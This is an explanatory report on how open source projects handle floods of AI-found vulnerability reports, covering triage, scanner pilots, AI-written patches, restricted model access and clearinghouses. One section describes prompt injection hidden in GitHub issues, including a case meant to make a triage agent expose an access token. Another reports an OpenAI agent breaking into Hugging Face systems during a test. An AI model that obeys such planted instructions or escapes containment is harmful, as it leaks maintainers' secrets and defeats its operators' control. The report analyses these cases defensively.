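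Duplicate detection is limited instead by what the tool can search. Drupal's archive of old emails helps when a new report resembles an old one. But projects often fix vulnerabilities without a CVE or an advisory. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, warns that a language model can turn one of these fixes into a report that looks new, and there may be no public record showing that it isn't. A tool that also searches the project's code history should catch more of these reports than one that searches only past reports.

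### Prompt injection

Unlike human readers, triage agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in a bug report in the hope that the agent will follow them. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is examining in one stream and can't reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is especially dangerous on GitHub, because anyone with an account can file a report and the agent may be able to run commands or change the project's code.

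In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million public issues, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one per 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that maintainers use for triage, code review or automated testing. In July 2026, for example, somebody filed an ordinary-looking bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicates to expose an access token, which works much like a password.

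The researchers then replayed the attacks against five models. Only one, a small, fast model, complied, in 19% of cases. This is still a concern because a project with a lot of reports has good reason to choose a small, cheap model for triage. No attack succeeded when the researchers removed hidden comments before the model read the text.

Removing hidden text is an easy precaution, but it doesn't help against instructions written in plain view. The study didn't count those, and it didn't cover private vulnerability reports. A project can limit the damage by giving its triage agent no access to secrets and letting it only suggest actions. An attacker might still get the agent to recommend closing a valid report, so a person should review those recommendations.

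Some projects use hidden text defensively. Nakibly and Babo found 345 cases, including text that keeps agents out of sections meant for people and text that makes agents identify themselves. Such text could catch senders who let an agent do everything, at least until agents learn to ignore it.

### What a strict filter loses

Every filter rejects some valid reports. Whether a filter is worth using depends on how many reports the maintainers could read without it. For example, a project might receive 100 reports, 15 of them valid, and spend four hours on each. A mild filter might remove half of the invalid reports and 5% of the valid ones, while a strict filter might remove 90% and 40%. These filter rates are invented, since nobody seems to have measured them for a real project.

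| Filter | Hours to read everything left | Valid reports found in 400 hours | Valid reports found in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 15 | 4 |
| Mild | 227 | 14 | 6 |
| Strict | 70 | 9 | 9 |

With 400 hours, the strict filter is a mistake because it discards six real vulnerabilities that the team had time to find. With 100 hours, the filter more than doubles the number of vulnerabilities found. Projects without a filter also lose reports when nobody gets to them. There is some sign of this in data from Liu and colleagues, where the share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026, although some of the recent ones may need more time.

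The table gives every valid report equal value, so it may understate the loss from a filter that excludes newcomers, some of whom would have become maintainers. Nelson made the related point that the special channels and moderation rules Rust had set up for AI-related problems work against the project's aim of being open and welcoming.

Filters based on content are therefore usually better than filters based on the sender. A newcomer can supply a reproducer or read a statement of intended use, but has no track record. Liu and colleagues followed their own advice on reproduction and checking when they reported 53 bugs found by AI. Maintainers had accepted 37 and rejected two by the time of writing. The researchers are experts and there was no comparison group, but the result suggests that requiring proof is unlikely to shut out careful reporters.

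### Guides and courses for maintainers

Most of these defences need a maintainer who knows how to set them up. Gascon's *The Maintainer's Guide to GitHub Security Advisories*, first released in October 2026, is for maintainers facing their first private report. It has a one-page cheat sheet for the first five minutes and ten short chapters, each of which opens with a description of the reader's situation so that readers can find the chapter they need. Gascon says the code change is usually small and beginners mostly get stuck on what to do next. Gascon also warns of traps in GitHub itself. For example, publishing an advisory deletes the private copy where the team built the fix, along with all the review comments.

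OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), published in May, argues that AI changes the speed of attacks, reports and fixes but not the basic principles of security. OpenSSF also advertises a free Linux Foundation course, Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI. On November 9, OpenSSF (2026) announced a new guide on the same subject. It had also joined MOSAIC, a group that coordinates standards for AI security, but the guide is more likely to help a maintainer who has many reports to handle.

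Mentoring offers closer teaching but reaches far fewer people. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026) invites applications for a twelve-week mentorship programme with nine projects, starting in January 2027. One project involves building an AI system that finds or patches vulnerabilities. A mentor from an earlier round reported that two of three mentees later became project maintainers.

Neither organisation appears to have published how many people have taken the new course or used the guides, so it isn't clear how close they are to their goal of reaching 100,000 maintainers. Enrolment figures would help, but many people who sign up for free online courses never finish them. It would be more informative to ask maintainers a few months later whether they had written a threat model or changed how they handle reports.

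## How those who scan check findings and propose fixes

Whoever runs the scanner can also do much of this sorting before a maintainer sees a report. Both would have to answer much the same questions, but a company with paid security researchers can spare the hours more easily than a volunteer can.

In Codename MDASH, a pilot from late 2026, GitHub and Microsoft had people check findings before sending them. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, from the same period, instead sends a model's reports directly to maintainers who have asked for them. Neither programme is part of the March grant, although all three companies contributed to it.

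### Codename MDASH

The pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All six had taken part in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so their maintainers already had some contact with GitHub.

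According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that the flaws were real and worked out fixes. They spent an average of about two days on each project.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so no more than about 5% of the raw findings reached a maintainer. Some of the rest were duplicates, so this doesn't mean the model was wrong 95% of the time.

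The cost of the manual checking depends on whether the "two days" per project was one researcher's time or that of all seven. One researcher would have spent about 96 hours on the six projects, or roughly one hour per report. Seven would have spent 672 hours, or nearly seven per report. At the roughly $400 an hour that Alpha-Omega paid for OpenSSL's audit, the checking would have cost between about $390 and $2,700 per report sent.

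By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, so at least 56% of the reports were good enough to act on. The true acceptance rate may be much higher, since some of the other 44 may still have been waiting for a fix. Of the 55 fixes, 14 had appeared in a release. The other 41 did not yet protect people who install only official versions. Drupal's core maintainers also struggled with the delay between fixing a flaw and releasing the fix.

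Anthropic's disclosure programme had a much lower repair rate, with about one known patch for every eight reports across 680 projects. MDASH had advantages besides the quality of its checking. It worked with six projects that had recently received money and training, and it supplied a worked-out fix with its reports. Many of the projects Anthropic contacted may have had nobody available to respond.

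ImageMagick's maintainer said that he used to need 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting a repair, and that the pilot's reports made the work much faster. At the old rate, reading all 99 reports would have taken 50 to 99 hours, so faster reading can't have saved more than that. The filtering probably saved more, because the projects would have needed 950 hours to read another 1,900 raw findings at 30 minutes each.

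### OSS Scanner

Anthropic's usual procedure is closer to MDASH's. The company or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and then writes to the maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company wanted a faster process because its models had produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them.

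By November 2, one company's backlog had 31,590 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. At four hours each and $400 an hour, reviewing them all would cost about $50 million, four times the March grant. The real cost would still be large, but it might be much lower than that because a specialist can dismiss some candidates in minutes.

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on October 8, leaves maintainers to check its findings. Its reports are "fully model-generated, without human review or triage", according to the launch announcement quoted in *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen argues that this solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it also solves one for maintainers depends on how much time they have.

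The service is free, but projects must sign up to receive its reports. A project's core maintainers apply by proposing a change to the scanner's GitHub repository. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the company accepts established projects that matter to infrastructure or users' security, and considers how many other projects depend on them and whether attackers can reach them remotely. New projects usually don't qualify. The company also says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

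According to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anthropic emails a project a bundle of reports after the first scan. They explain each suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when available, how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can specify which inputs an attacker might control, how to rate severity and what sort of patch they would find useful. This lets them directly supply the kind of statement of intended use that Jacob Finkelman recommends.

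An unchecked finding also has no automatic 90-day publication deadline. If Anthropic later validates it through the usual procedure, a 90-day period may begin when it notifies the maintainers. This is fair, since maintainers should not have to disprove a model's mistake under a deadline. Projects can pause the reports, or leave the service and go back to receiving only checked findings.

### How often the scanner is wrong

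Anthropic had penetration testers, who are paid to look for security weaknesses, assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, drawn from 48 projects.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but a duplicate | 11 | 11% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

An error rate of 1% is remarkably low, given that only 5% of reports to curl were valid in mid-2025. But the test covered only 97 findings, so the true rate could easily be several percent. It also excluded findings of lower severity. The testers applied Anthropic's criteria, and maintainers may be stricter, as curl's team was with its Mythos report. Anthropic warned that the scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions.

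Duplicates were a much larger problem than invented flaws in this sample. VulnCheck also found many duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of disclosed findings, where withdrawn and duplicate entries together outnumbered fixed vulnerabilities. It cited this as a reason to doubt the 91.4% true-positive rate Anthropic was then reporting. The ledger counts and the rate can both be right, because Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives. But a maintainer who receives two reports of the same real flaw still has to recognise the second as a duplicate.

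Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation gives the most favourable account of the unchecked reports. He told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's, including raw model output, were as good as people's reports and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can run it and verify the flaw right away, and OpenSSL has employees who can do this. Anthropic does not appear to have announced how many projects have joined, so it is unclear how many other maintainers share his view.

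### When another person's check saves time

Outsiders who check findings save maintainers little time if the maintainers don't trust the result. If maintainers spent four hours on each of the 97 findings in Anthropic's test, they would spend 388 hours. If the testers first checked all 97 and removed the 12 duplicate and invalid ones, but the maintainers examined the rest just as carefully, the maintainers would still spend 340 hours, only 48 fewer.

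If the maintainers trusted the testers enough to spend only an hour on each remaining report, their total would fall to 85 hours. Most of the time saved therefore comes from shorter checks by maintainers rather than from removing bad reports, but only when the reports are already good. Removing findings mattered a great deal in MDASH, where at least 95% of the raw findings never became reports.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) says he thinks the hard part is now deciding which findings are real, and that outside researchers can't meaningfully help with this unless the maintainers already trust them. He argues that a stranger's report is worth about as much to maintainers as the output of a model they could run themselves.

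This seems slightly too pessimistic for memory errors, because a maintainer can run a working exploit and confirm the crash without trusting anyone. It better describes disputes about scope and severity, where the evidence is someone's judgement. MDASH's researchers benefited because GitHub had already worked with the six projects. An unknown company that did equally careful checks would probably save maintainers less time.

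A project's own foundation can also check findings. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes an ongoing effort to scan Apache projects against their written threat models and remove findings that are out of scope. Apache became interested after people from Alpha-Omega ran Mythos scans on two of its projects and the results were detailed enough to be useful. As with the engineers in residence, the maintainers know the people who judge the findings. A donation from Anthropic helps pay for the work.

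### How an AI system writes a patch

Once someone has confirmed a flaw, an AI agent such as CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, can also try to repair it.

The agent first reproduces the flaw, because it needs a failing run to tell whether a change has helped. It then looks for the cause with tools such as a debugger and a code browser. The cause may be far from where the program crashes. In one of Google's examples, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. The patch changed only a few lines, but working out which ones was difficult.

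Next the agent edits the code and rebuilds the program. It runs the project's existing tests to see whether the change broke anything, and runs the reproducer again to confirm the flaw is gone. CodeMender can also fuzz the new version. A separate model checks the new code against the old for unintended changes, and the agent revises the patch if there are any.

Finally, a person reviews the result. When Google announced CodeMender, the company's researchers were still checking every patch before sending it to a project. Google had contributed 72 security fixes to open source in the preceding six months, some to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Anthropic's commercial product, Claude Security, puts the patch for each validated finding in a separate branch of the code, where the customer can inspect the changes and decide whether to accept them.

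CodeMender can also change code that has no known flaw to make a whole type of mistake harder to exploit. In 2023, attackers exploited a memory flaw in libwebp, a widely used image library, to break into iPhones. Google has since used CodeMender to add annotations to libwebp that make the compiler insert checks on memory access. Changes like this could eventually reduce the number of reports, but they alter more code than an ordinary fix, so maintainers have more to review.

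### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Suppose a program has room for a 1,024-byte message, and a reproducer crashes it with a 5,000-byte message. An AI agent adds a rule that rejects any message over 4,096 bytes. The reproducer no longer crashes the program, and the project's existing tests pass because they all use short messages. But an attacker can still crash the program with a 2,000-byte message.

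The agent could also make the opposite mistake and reject every message over 500 bytes. That would stop the attack, but it would break the program for anyone who sends a legitimate message of 800 bytes. The automatic checks would not reveal the problem unless a test happened to use a message of that length.

Both mistakes get through because the reproducer is a single example of the flaw and the existing tests were usually written before anyone knew about it. When developers fix a vulnerability themselves, they often write new tests that cover more of what the repaired code should do. The academic paper *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* used such tests to check AI-written patches from three leading repair systems for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 projects. Of the patches that passed the usual checks, the reproducer and the existing tests, over 40% failed the developers' new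 tests.

Some of those failures may be less serious than they sound, because a patch might fix the vulnerability but fail a developer's test that requires a particular error message or way of handling bad input. Newer models may also do better than the systems in the study. Even so, a maintainer can't accept a patch just because its author says the tests pass, and would have good reason to reject one that fixes the vulnerability but behaves differently from the rest of the program.

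Reviewing AI-written changes can itself become a burden. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, a developer describes letting Jules, Google's coding agent, work on two small projects while he was on a cruise. He came home to more than 120 proposed changes and set aside a morning to review them. They were about five different sets of changes, which Jules had resubmitted each day because nobody had accepted the earlier ones. Jules had found real issues, but none of its fixes was quite right.

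This was one person's experiment, and a simple check for earlier proposals would have removed most of the duplicates. The imperfect solutions are harder to deal with, because someone has to understand the code to find their flaws. Automated tests do not run on private fixes on GitHub, so a maintainer who receives a patch for one also has to run the tests separately or trust the results the sender reports.

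Mistakes in security patches are also more harmful than ordinary bugs, because an incomplete fix can lead attackers to a hole that is still open. Reviewers therefore have reason to vary the reproducer before releasing a patch, for example by sending messages of several lengths in the case above.

### Which projects each design helps

The value of a proposed fix depends on which part of the work is slow. A maintainer of Netty, a library for building network programs and one of the six in the MDASH pilot, said the bottleneck is no longer finding vulnerabilities but fixing them, which depends entirely on the maintainers' limited time. At curl, by contrast, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, that assessing a report takes hours to days and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Reports to curl rarely include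 a fix.

Stenberg mainly needs someone to settle whether a bug is a vulnerability, so a patch would save him less time than it would save Netty's maintainers. He also notes that better reports take more time to assess.

MDASH saves maintainers more time per report, because its researchers do most of the checking and some of the repair. It is the better design for projects that depend on volunteers, provided the researchers have some standing with those projects. OSS Scanner is better suited to a project like OpenSSL, which has paid engineers who can run an exploit and write a fix the same day. Such a project also has more time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, because it doesn't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. A free bundle of unchecked reports would lengthen the backlog of a volunteer who is already behind, as Anthropic recognises in its advice on who should enrol.

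Even well-checked reports need someone to receive them. From September 17 to October 6, the OpenJS Foundation's CVE team paused all its security work to let people rest, and Express, another of the MDASH projects, publicly joined the break. The team watched for emergencies but published no CVEs in those three weeks, according to Gascón (2026) in *Newsletter #017*. September was still its busiest month so far, with 34 CVEs published before the pause. At eight hours per repair, the average of 16 or 17 MDASH reports per project would take over 130 hours to fix, and a proposed fix reduces that time only to the extent that the maintainer can rely on it.

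Companies have been more willing to pay for computing than for people to do this work. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open source security, nearly three times the size of the March grant, through its Defender Advantage Fund, according to TNW (2026). The fund supports patching in widely used projects, automated scanning and repair that others can copy, and designs that remove whole types of attack. Credits can't pay a maintainer's salary, but they can produce many more patches that someone has to review.

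MDASH's dependence on people also limits how many projects it can cover. If its two days per project are one researcher's time, the 10,000 projects that Alpha-Omega hopes to reach would take 20,000 working days. The same seven researchers would need about twelve years to cover them all once, and most of the code would have changed by then.

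## Early access to restricted models and shared clearinghouses

Alpha-Omega's aim of equipping 10,000 projects ahead of attackers depends on maintainers finding flaws, fixing them and getting the fixes onto users' machines while attackers still lack a comparable model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company restricted its strongest models to give defenders "a window of time".

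### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic began sharing Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. By that estimate, the head start from early access would end between December 2026 and June 2027.

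Suppose a project needs two weeks to scan its code, eight weeks to check the findings, and six weeks to write and release the fixes. Most users then take twelve weeks to install the new version, for a total of 28 weeks. The six weeks roughly match the 41 days curl once took from report to release, and the other durations are invented. The table applies these durations to the three dates on which Anthropic opened or widened access.

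| Project gets access | Most users have the fixes | If rivals catch up on December 2, 2026 | If rivals catch up on June 2, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2026 | October 20, 2026 | Six weeks early | Seven months early |
| June 2, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | Two weeks late | Five and a half months early |
| October 6, 2026 | April 20, 2027 | Four and a half months late | Six weeks early |

A project that gets access in October can finish too late even if it works as fast as one that started in April. Late access still helps, because each flaw the project fixes in time is one fewer for attackers to use.

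After waiting for admission, projects face further delays. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs said that month that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open source flaws found recently had a patch. His company sells security tools, but Anthropic's figures also show repairs far behind discoveries.

Maintainers have little control over when users install a fix. Attackers exploited Drupal's installer flaw about a day after the advisory, so users who are slow to update can be in more danger just after a fix comes out than before.

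Anthropic's estimate is also about other AI companies. Attackers could get a model sooner by stealing one, or later if every company restricts its own. A project that searched its code with Mythos Preview in April may also have to search again when a stronger model appears. Language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic. Zemlin called this transition the most dangerous period, because attackers might gain a significant advantage while everyone else adjusts.

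### Working out whom to trust

An AI company that wants to help maintainers without helping attackers has to tell the two apart. This is hard in open source because people can contribute under pseudonyms, and the only maintainer of a critical library may have no employer to confirm who they are. Michael Winser of Alpha-Omega has proposed a trust graph of 10,000 known projects, the number the programme hopes to reach.

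A trust graph is a map of who vouches for whom. For example, an AI company might already know the Apache Airflow team, which has personally contacted the maintainers of some of the projects Airflow relies on. If the team vouches for 16 of those projects, the company can offer all of them access without investigating each from scratch. The graph could also help someone with a serious finding reach the right person.

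Mistakes would spread along the same links. In 2024, developers discovered that someone had hidden a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years earning its maintainer's trust. Vouching might well have given that person access. It could also miss a careful maintainer who works alone and whom nobody on the map has met. Vouching would probably work best for deciding whom to check first, with some limit on what a newly admitted person can do.

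### Project Glasswing and the programmes that followed

Anthropic launched Glasswing with eleven partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company looked for organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

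In the same June post, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred members are at most 0.1% of that number, though some, such as the Linux Foundation, represent many projects.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. Beyond those credits, the model cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it read and $125 per million it wrote. A search that read ten million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375. If the March grant were divided equally among 10,000 projects, each would get $1,250, enough for about three such searches.

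Maintainers could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, and Zemlin wrote that Glasswing was meant to give them the tools for free. It is unclear how many got direct access. Curl's maintainers received a report from someone else who had the model, so they could check the findings but could not query the model or correct its assumptions about curl.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its Cyber Verification Program for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's generally available models block most security work, so a model may refuse to help maintainers outside the programme test a report about their own code. The company says it is trying to reduce such refusals for people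 writing secure code.

Anthropic has also begun to offer the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, enterprise customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns findings and suggested fixes but doesn't let customers ask for a working attack. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders. However, the service is meant for code that the customer owns, and anyone can copy an open source project into their own repository, so ownership is little evidence of a customer's intentions. Even without a working attack, a detailed list of unfixed flaws would be useful to an attacker.

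OpenAI followed Glasswing with two programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak, according to Poireault. The first gives vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions on security work. In May, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.5 optimised for security research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet, in which experts use its models to help maintainers confirm flaws and get fixes accepted. This help is closer to what an overloaded project needs than access alone, but it is unclear how many maintainers any of these programmes has reached.

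In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence, 80 times the size of the March grant. The money is for AI tools, training and technical help, and goes first to operators of essential services in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Open source projects may benefit indirectly if those operators pay to repair the components they use. The same article reports that an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Vetting users doesn't prevent such incidents, which happen when a developer fails to contain its own model.

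### Anthropic's later gifts

Most of what Anthropic has announced since March is clearly separate from the $12.5 million grant. The $100 million and the later $35 million for open source security are credits for using its models, not cash. The $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which is not part of the grant.

It is still unclear whether the $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF was a new gift or part of the $12.5 million grant. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had made the full $4 million in donations "through Project Glasswing", which makes a new gift somewhat more likely. If it was new, the two Linux Foundation programmes have received at least $15 million from the donors since March; otherwise, the total from the two announcements is still $12.5 million.

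On October 8, Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term effort that starts with critical infrastructure and open source software. Operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks get access to Anthropic's models, threat research and on-site engineers. Open source projects get OSS Scanner and its unchecked reports, even though many small projects are also short of engineers. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

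### How a clearinghouse works

Early access to restricted models lets more people find the same flaw. If five companies scan one library and each reports the same mistake in different words, its maintainer may spend twenty hours on triage, at four hours per report. A shared clearinghouse collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and passes on the rest. The maintainer would then get one report and save up to sixteen hours.

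On June 25, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a clearinghouse whose founding members include all five corporate groups behind the March grant, along with banks, telecoms companies and security vendors. Alpha-Omega provides seed funding, so some of the March money may have gone to Akrites, but the announcement doesn't give the amount or its source. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member has to pay a fee and lend between one and ten engineers. With about 20 founding members, that would mean 20 to 200 engineers, compared with the 26 in Alpha-Omega's residence programme.

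Francis Perron, who directs the Akrites response team, confirmed its four steps on the oss-security mailing list (Perron (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*):

1. Intake: Akrites receives a finding from a member or another reporter.
2. Duplicate removal and validation: the team groups reports of the same flaw and checks that it is real.
3. Private repair: engineers prepare a patch, ideally with the project's maintainers involved early.
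4. Synchronised disclosure: the project publishes the flaw and its fix through its existing process, after giving the people who package the software time to prepare.

The second step is harder than comparing text because one mistake can cause different crashes, and separate mistakes can crash a program at the same line. If the team wrongly merges two flaws, it may fix one and close the report of the other. Running every reporter's reproducer against the finished patch can catch this error, since any that still works points to a flaw the patch missed.

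By default, Akrites will wait until it has a patch ready before sending a project a finding. This should help Netty more than curl, whose maintainers would still have to judge whether each bug is a vulnerability.

Christopher Robinson, now chief technology officer of both Akrites and the OpenSSF, told Poireault in August that he had already received thousands of reports, an estimated 30% of them duplicates. Among 2,000 reports, that would be 600 duplicates and up to 2,400 hours of triage that maintainers could avoid. The actual saving would be smaller because maintainers can often recognise a duplicate quickly.

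The platform was still a first draft in August. Its engineers were building it on VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's system for coordinating disclosures, and adding language models to find duplicates and write patches. Experts from the member companies were about to test its security. Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September and planned to release the software for anyone to use. It is unclear whether Akrites met that date. The thousands of reports show demand for a clearinghouse, but Akrites does not appear to have published a count of flaws repaired through the platform, which would help show whether it works.

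### Athena, Gold Eagle and the other coalitions

Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open source software, had announced a similar coalition called Athena less than two weeks before Akrites. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* noted the resemblance. The US government followed in July with Gold Eagle, which the White House also calls a clearinghouse.

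| Clearinghouse | Who runs it | What it does | Results or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, with industry members | Validates findings, prepares patches and coordinates disclosure | Thousands of reports by August, platform due in September |
| Athena | Chainguard, with about two dozen other companies | Combines findings and builds protected versions before disclosure | Over 20,000 findings and 2,000 patches across 500 projects by late June |
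| Gold Eagle | US government, with private partners | Intended to receive and patch flaws in open source and critical infrastructure | Launched in July, no published results known |

Athena's figures, reported in SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026), average about 40 findings and four patches per project. The unpatched findings may include duplicates and false alarms as well as flaws that still need repair. The coalition "developed" these patches, but maintainers may not have accepted them. Even so, its members clearly had a reason to work together. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks with access to the newest models had found vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix.

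Gold Eagle is meant to involve the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the Department of Defense. The government could be especially useful at the last stage, when fixes have to be installed, because it already deals with the operators who install them. But the Department of Defense also carries out cyber operations, so some foreign maintainers and researchers may hesitate to tell it about unfixed flaws.

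Three other efforts began between May and July. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, backed by $5 billion, focuses on the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use and that are currently at risk. The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), from the Linux Foundation's financial industry forum, FINOS, aims to speed up repairs. NVIDIA introduced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which joined the Linux Foundation on September 14 to build a shared set of open defence tools (Linux Foundation, 2026).

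### Fixes for members first

Members of a clearinghouse could protect themselves while everyone else remains exposed. This gap is part of Athena's design, because the coalition rebuilds affected projects as hardened versions before the public learns of the flaw. Chainguard replies that this early protection provides time, and that the goal is still a lasting fix in the original project. After building a fix and protecting against the flaw, Athena passes the finding to Akrites for disclosure.

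Some open source projects already give early notice, including curl, which gives distributors up to seven days. The case for such a short delay is strong, but it weakens as the delay grows or more recipients are added. Anyone who receives a rebuilt version may be able to work out the flaw from it while other users have no fix to install.

Akrites promises to return fixes to each project on its maintainers' terms and to help critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can strike. Its organisers say they will judge success by deployment, not publication. Hospitals and power companies have a good claim to extra help, but the launch announcement sets no limit on how early any member may receive a fix, and Akrites sells three levels of membership with different benefits. A published limit like curl's would answer much of this objection.

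### A store of unfixed flaws

A clearinghouse also gathers many secrets in one place, but the organisers cite the danger of leaks as a reason to centralise. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites' founding members, argues that every extra party that knows of an unpatched vulnerability makes a leak more likely, and compares such a flaw to a weapon.

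If 20 companies independently know about the same flaw, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it before it is fixed, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If they all report it to a clearinghouse with the same 1% risk, the chance rises to about 19%, because the companies still know about the flaw and the clearinghouse is now a 21st possible source of a leak. The clearinghouse reduces the risk only if it gets the flaw fixed sooner or persuades some companies not to search separately.

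The added risk is small for a single flaw, but the larger worry is that one break-in could expose every unfixed flaw in the store. Akrites says preventing leaks is its first design priority, and it planned a security audit and a simulated attack before accepting automated reports. Those precautions are necessary, but fast repair is a better one because a stolen list is much less useful once users have installed the fixes.

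### Several clearinghouses for one maintainer

Six new coalitions and programmes appeared between May and July 2026, and a maintainer could hear about the same flaw from several of them. Albert Veli (2026) warned in the oss-security discussion that Akrites might split the community and create parallel processes, since a private list already coordinated fixes among Linux distributors. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that this list only helps with the last step, after a project has checked and fixed the flaw. Perron agreed and said Akrites was already looking at how to work with the list.

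Akrites, Athena and Gold Eagle overlap because all three take in vulnerability findings. Athena's agreement to pass its findings to Akrites should prevent some duplicate reports. Anthropic says it supports both Akrites and Gold Eagle, but there is no public account of how those two will compare findings. Comparing findings to reduce duplication would mean sharing details of unfixed flaws more widely, which may increase the risk of a leak.

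Cryptographic hashes wouldn't solve this. A hash is a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text. Anthropic published hashes of some unfixed flaws in April so that it could later prove it had known about them. But two reports that describe the same mistake in different words produce different hashes, so someone still has to read both.

Another concern in that discussion was control. Eli Schwartz had heard that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" if a project didn't publish a fix fast enough. David A. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that this applies only when a critical package has no active maintainer. The launch announcement supports his account but doesn't define how long a maintainer can be silent before a project counts as abandoned. Active teams can go quiet too, as the OpenJS Foundation's CVE team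 did when it stopped publishing for three weeks in September to rest. A clear waiting period and several attempts at contact would help distinguish an abandoned package from one whose maintainer is on holiday.

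## Whether AI firms are paying for a problem they caused

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop AI models that people use to find and report vulnerabilities, and all three paid into the March grant. Critics pointed this out the same month. Sourav Rudra's headline for It's FOSS described the grant as AI companies paying to fix a problem that their own tools "helped create". heise's *AI Slop vs. Open Source* named coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code as the cause of the problem. The Stack illustrated *7 tech companies worth trillions pledge $12.5m to open source security* with a picture of an actor playing Ebenezer Scrooge.

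According to the Linux Foundation, Greg Kroah-Hartman referred in the donors' own press release to "the problem that AI tools are causing today", and Stormy Peters of AWS agreed that advanced models were creating the challenges. Hardly anyone disputes that AI is part of the cause, but people disagree about how much of the harm the donors are responsible for, whether $12.5 million is enough, what the companies get in return, and whether a different remedy would work better.

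### How much of the work the donors caused

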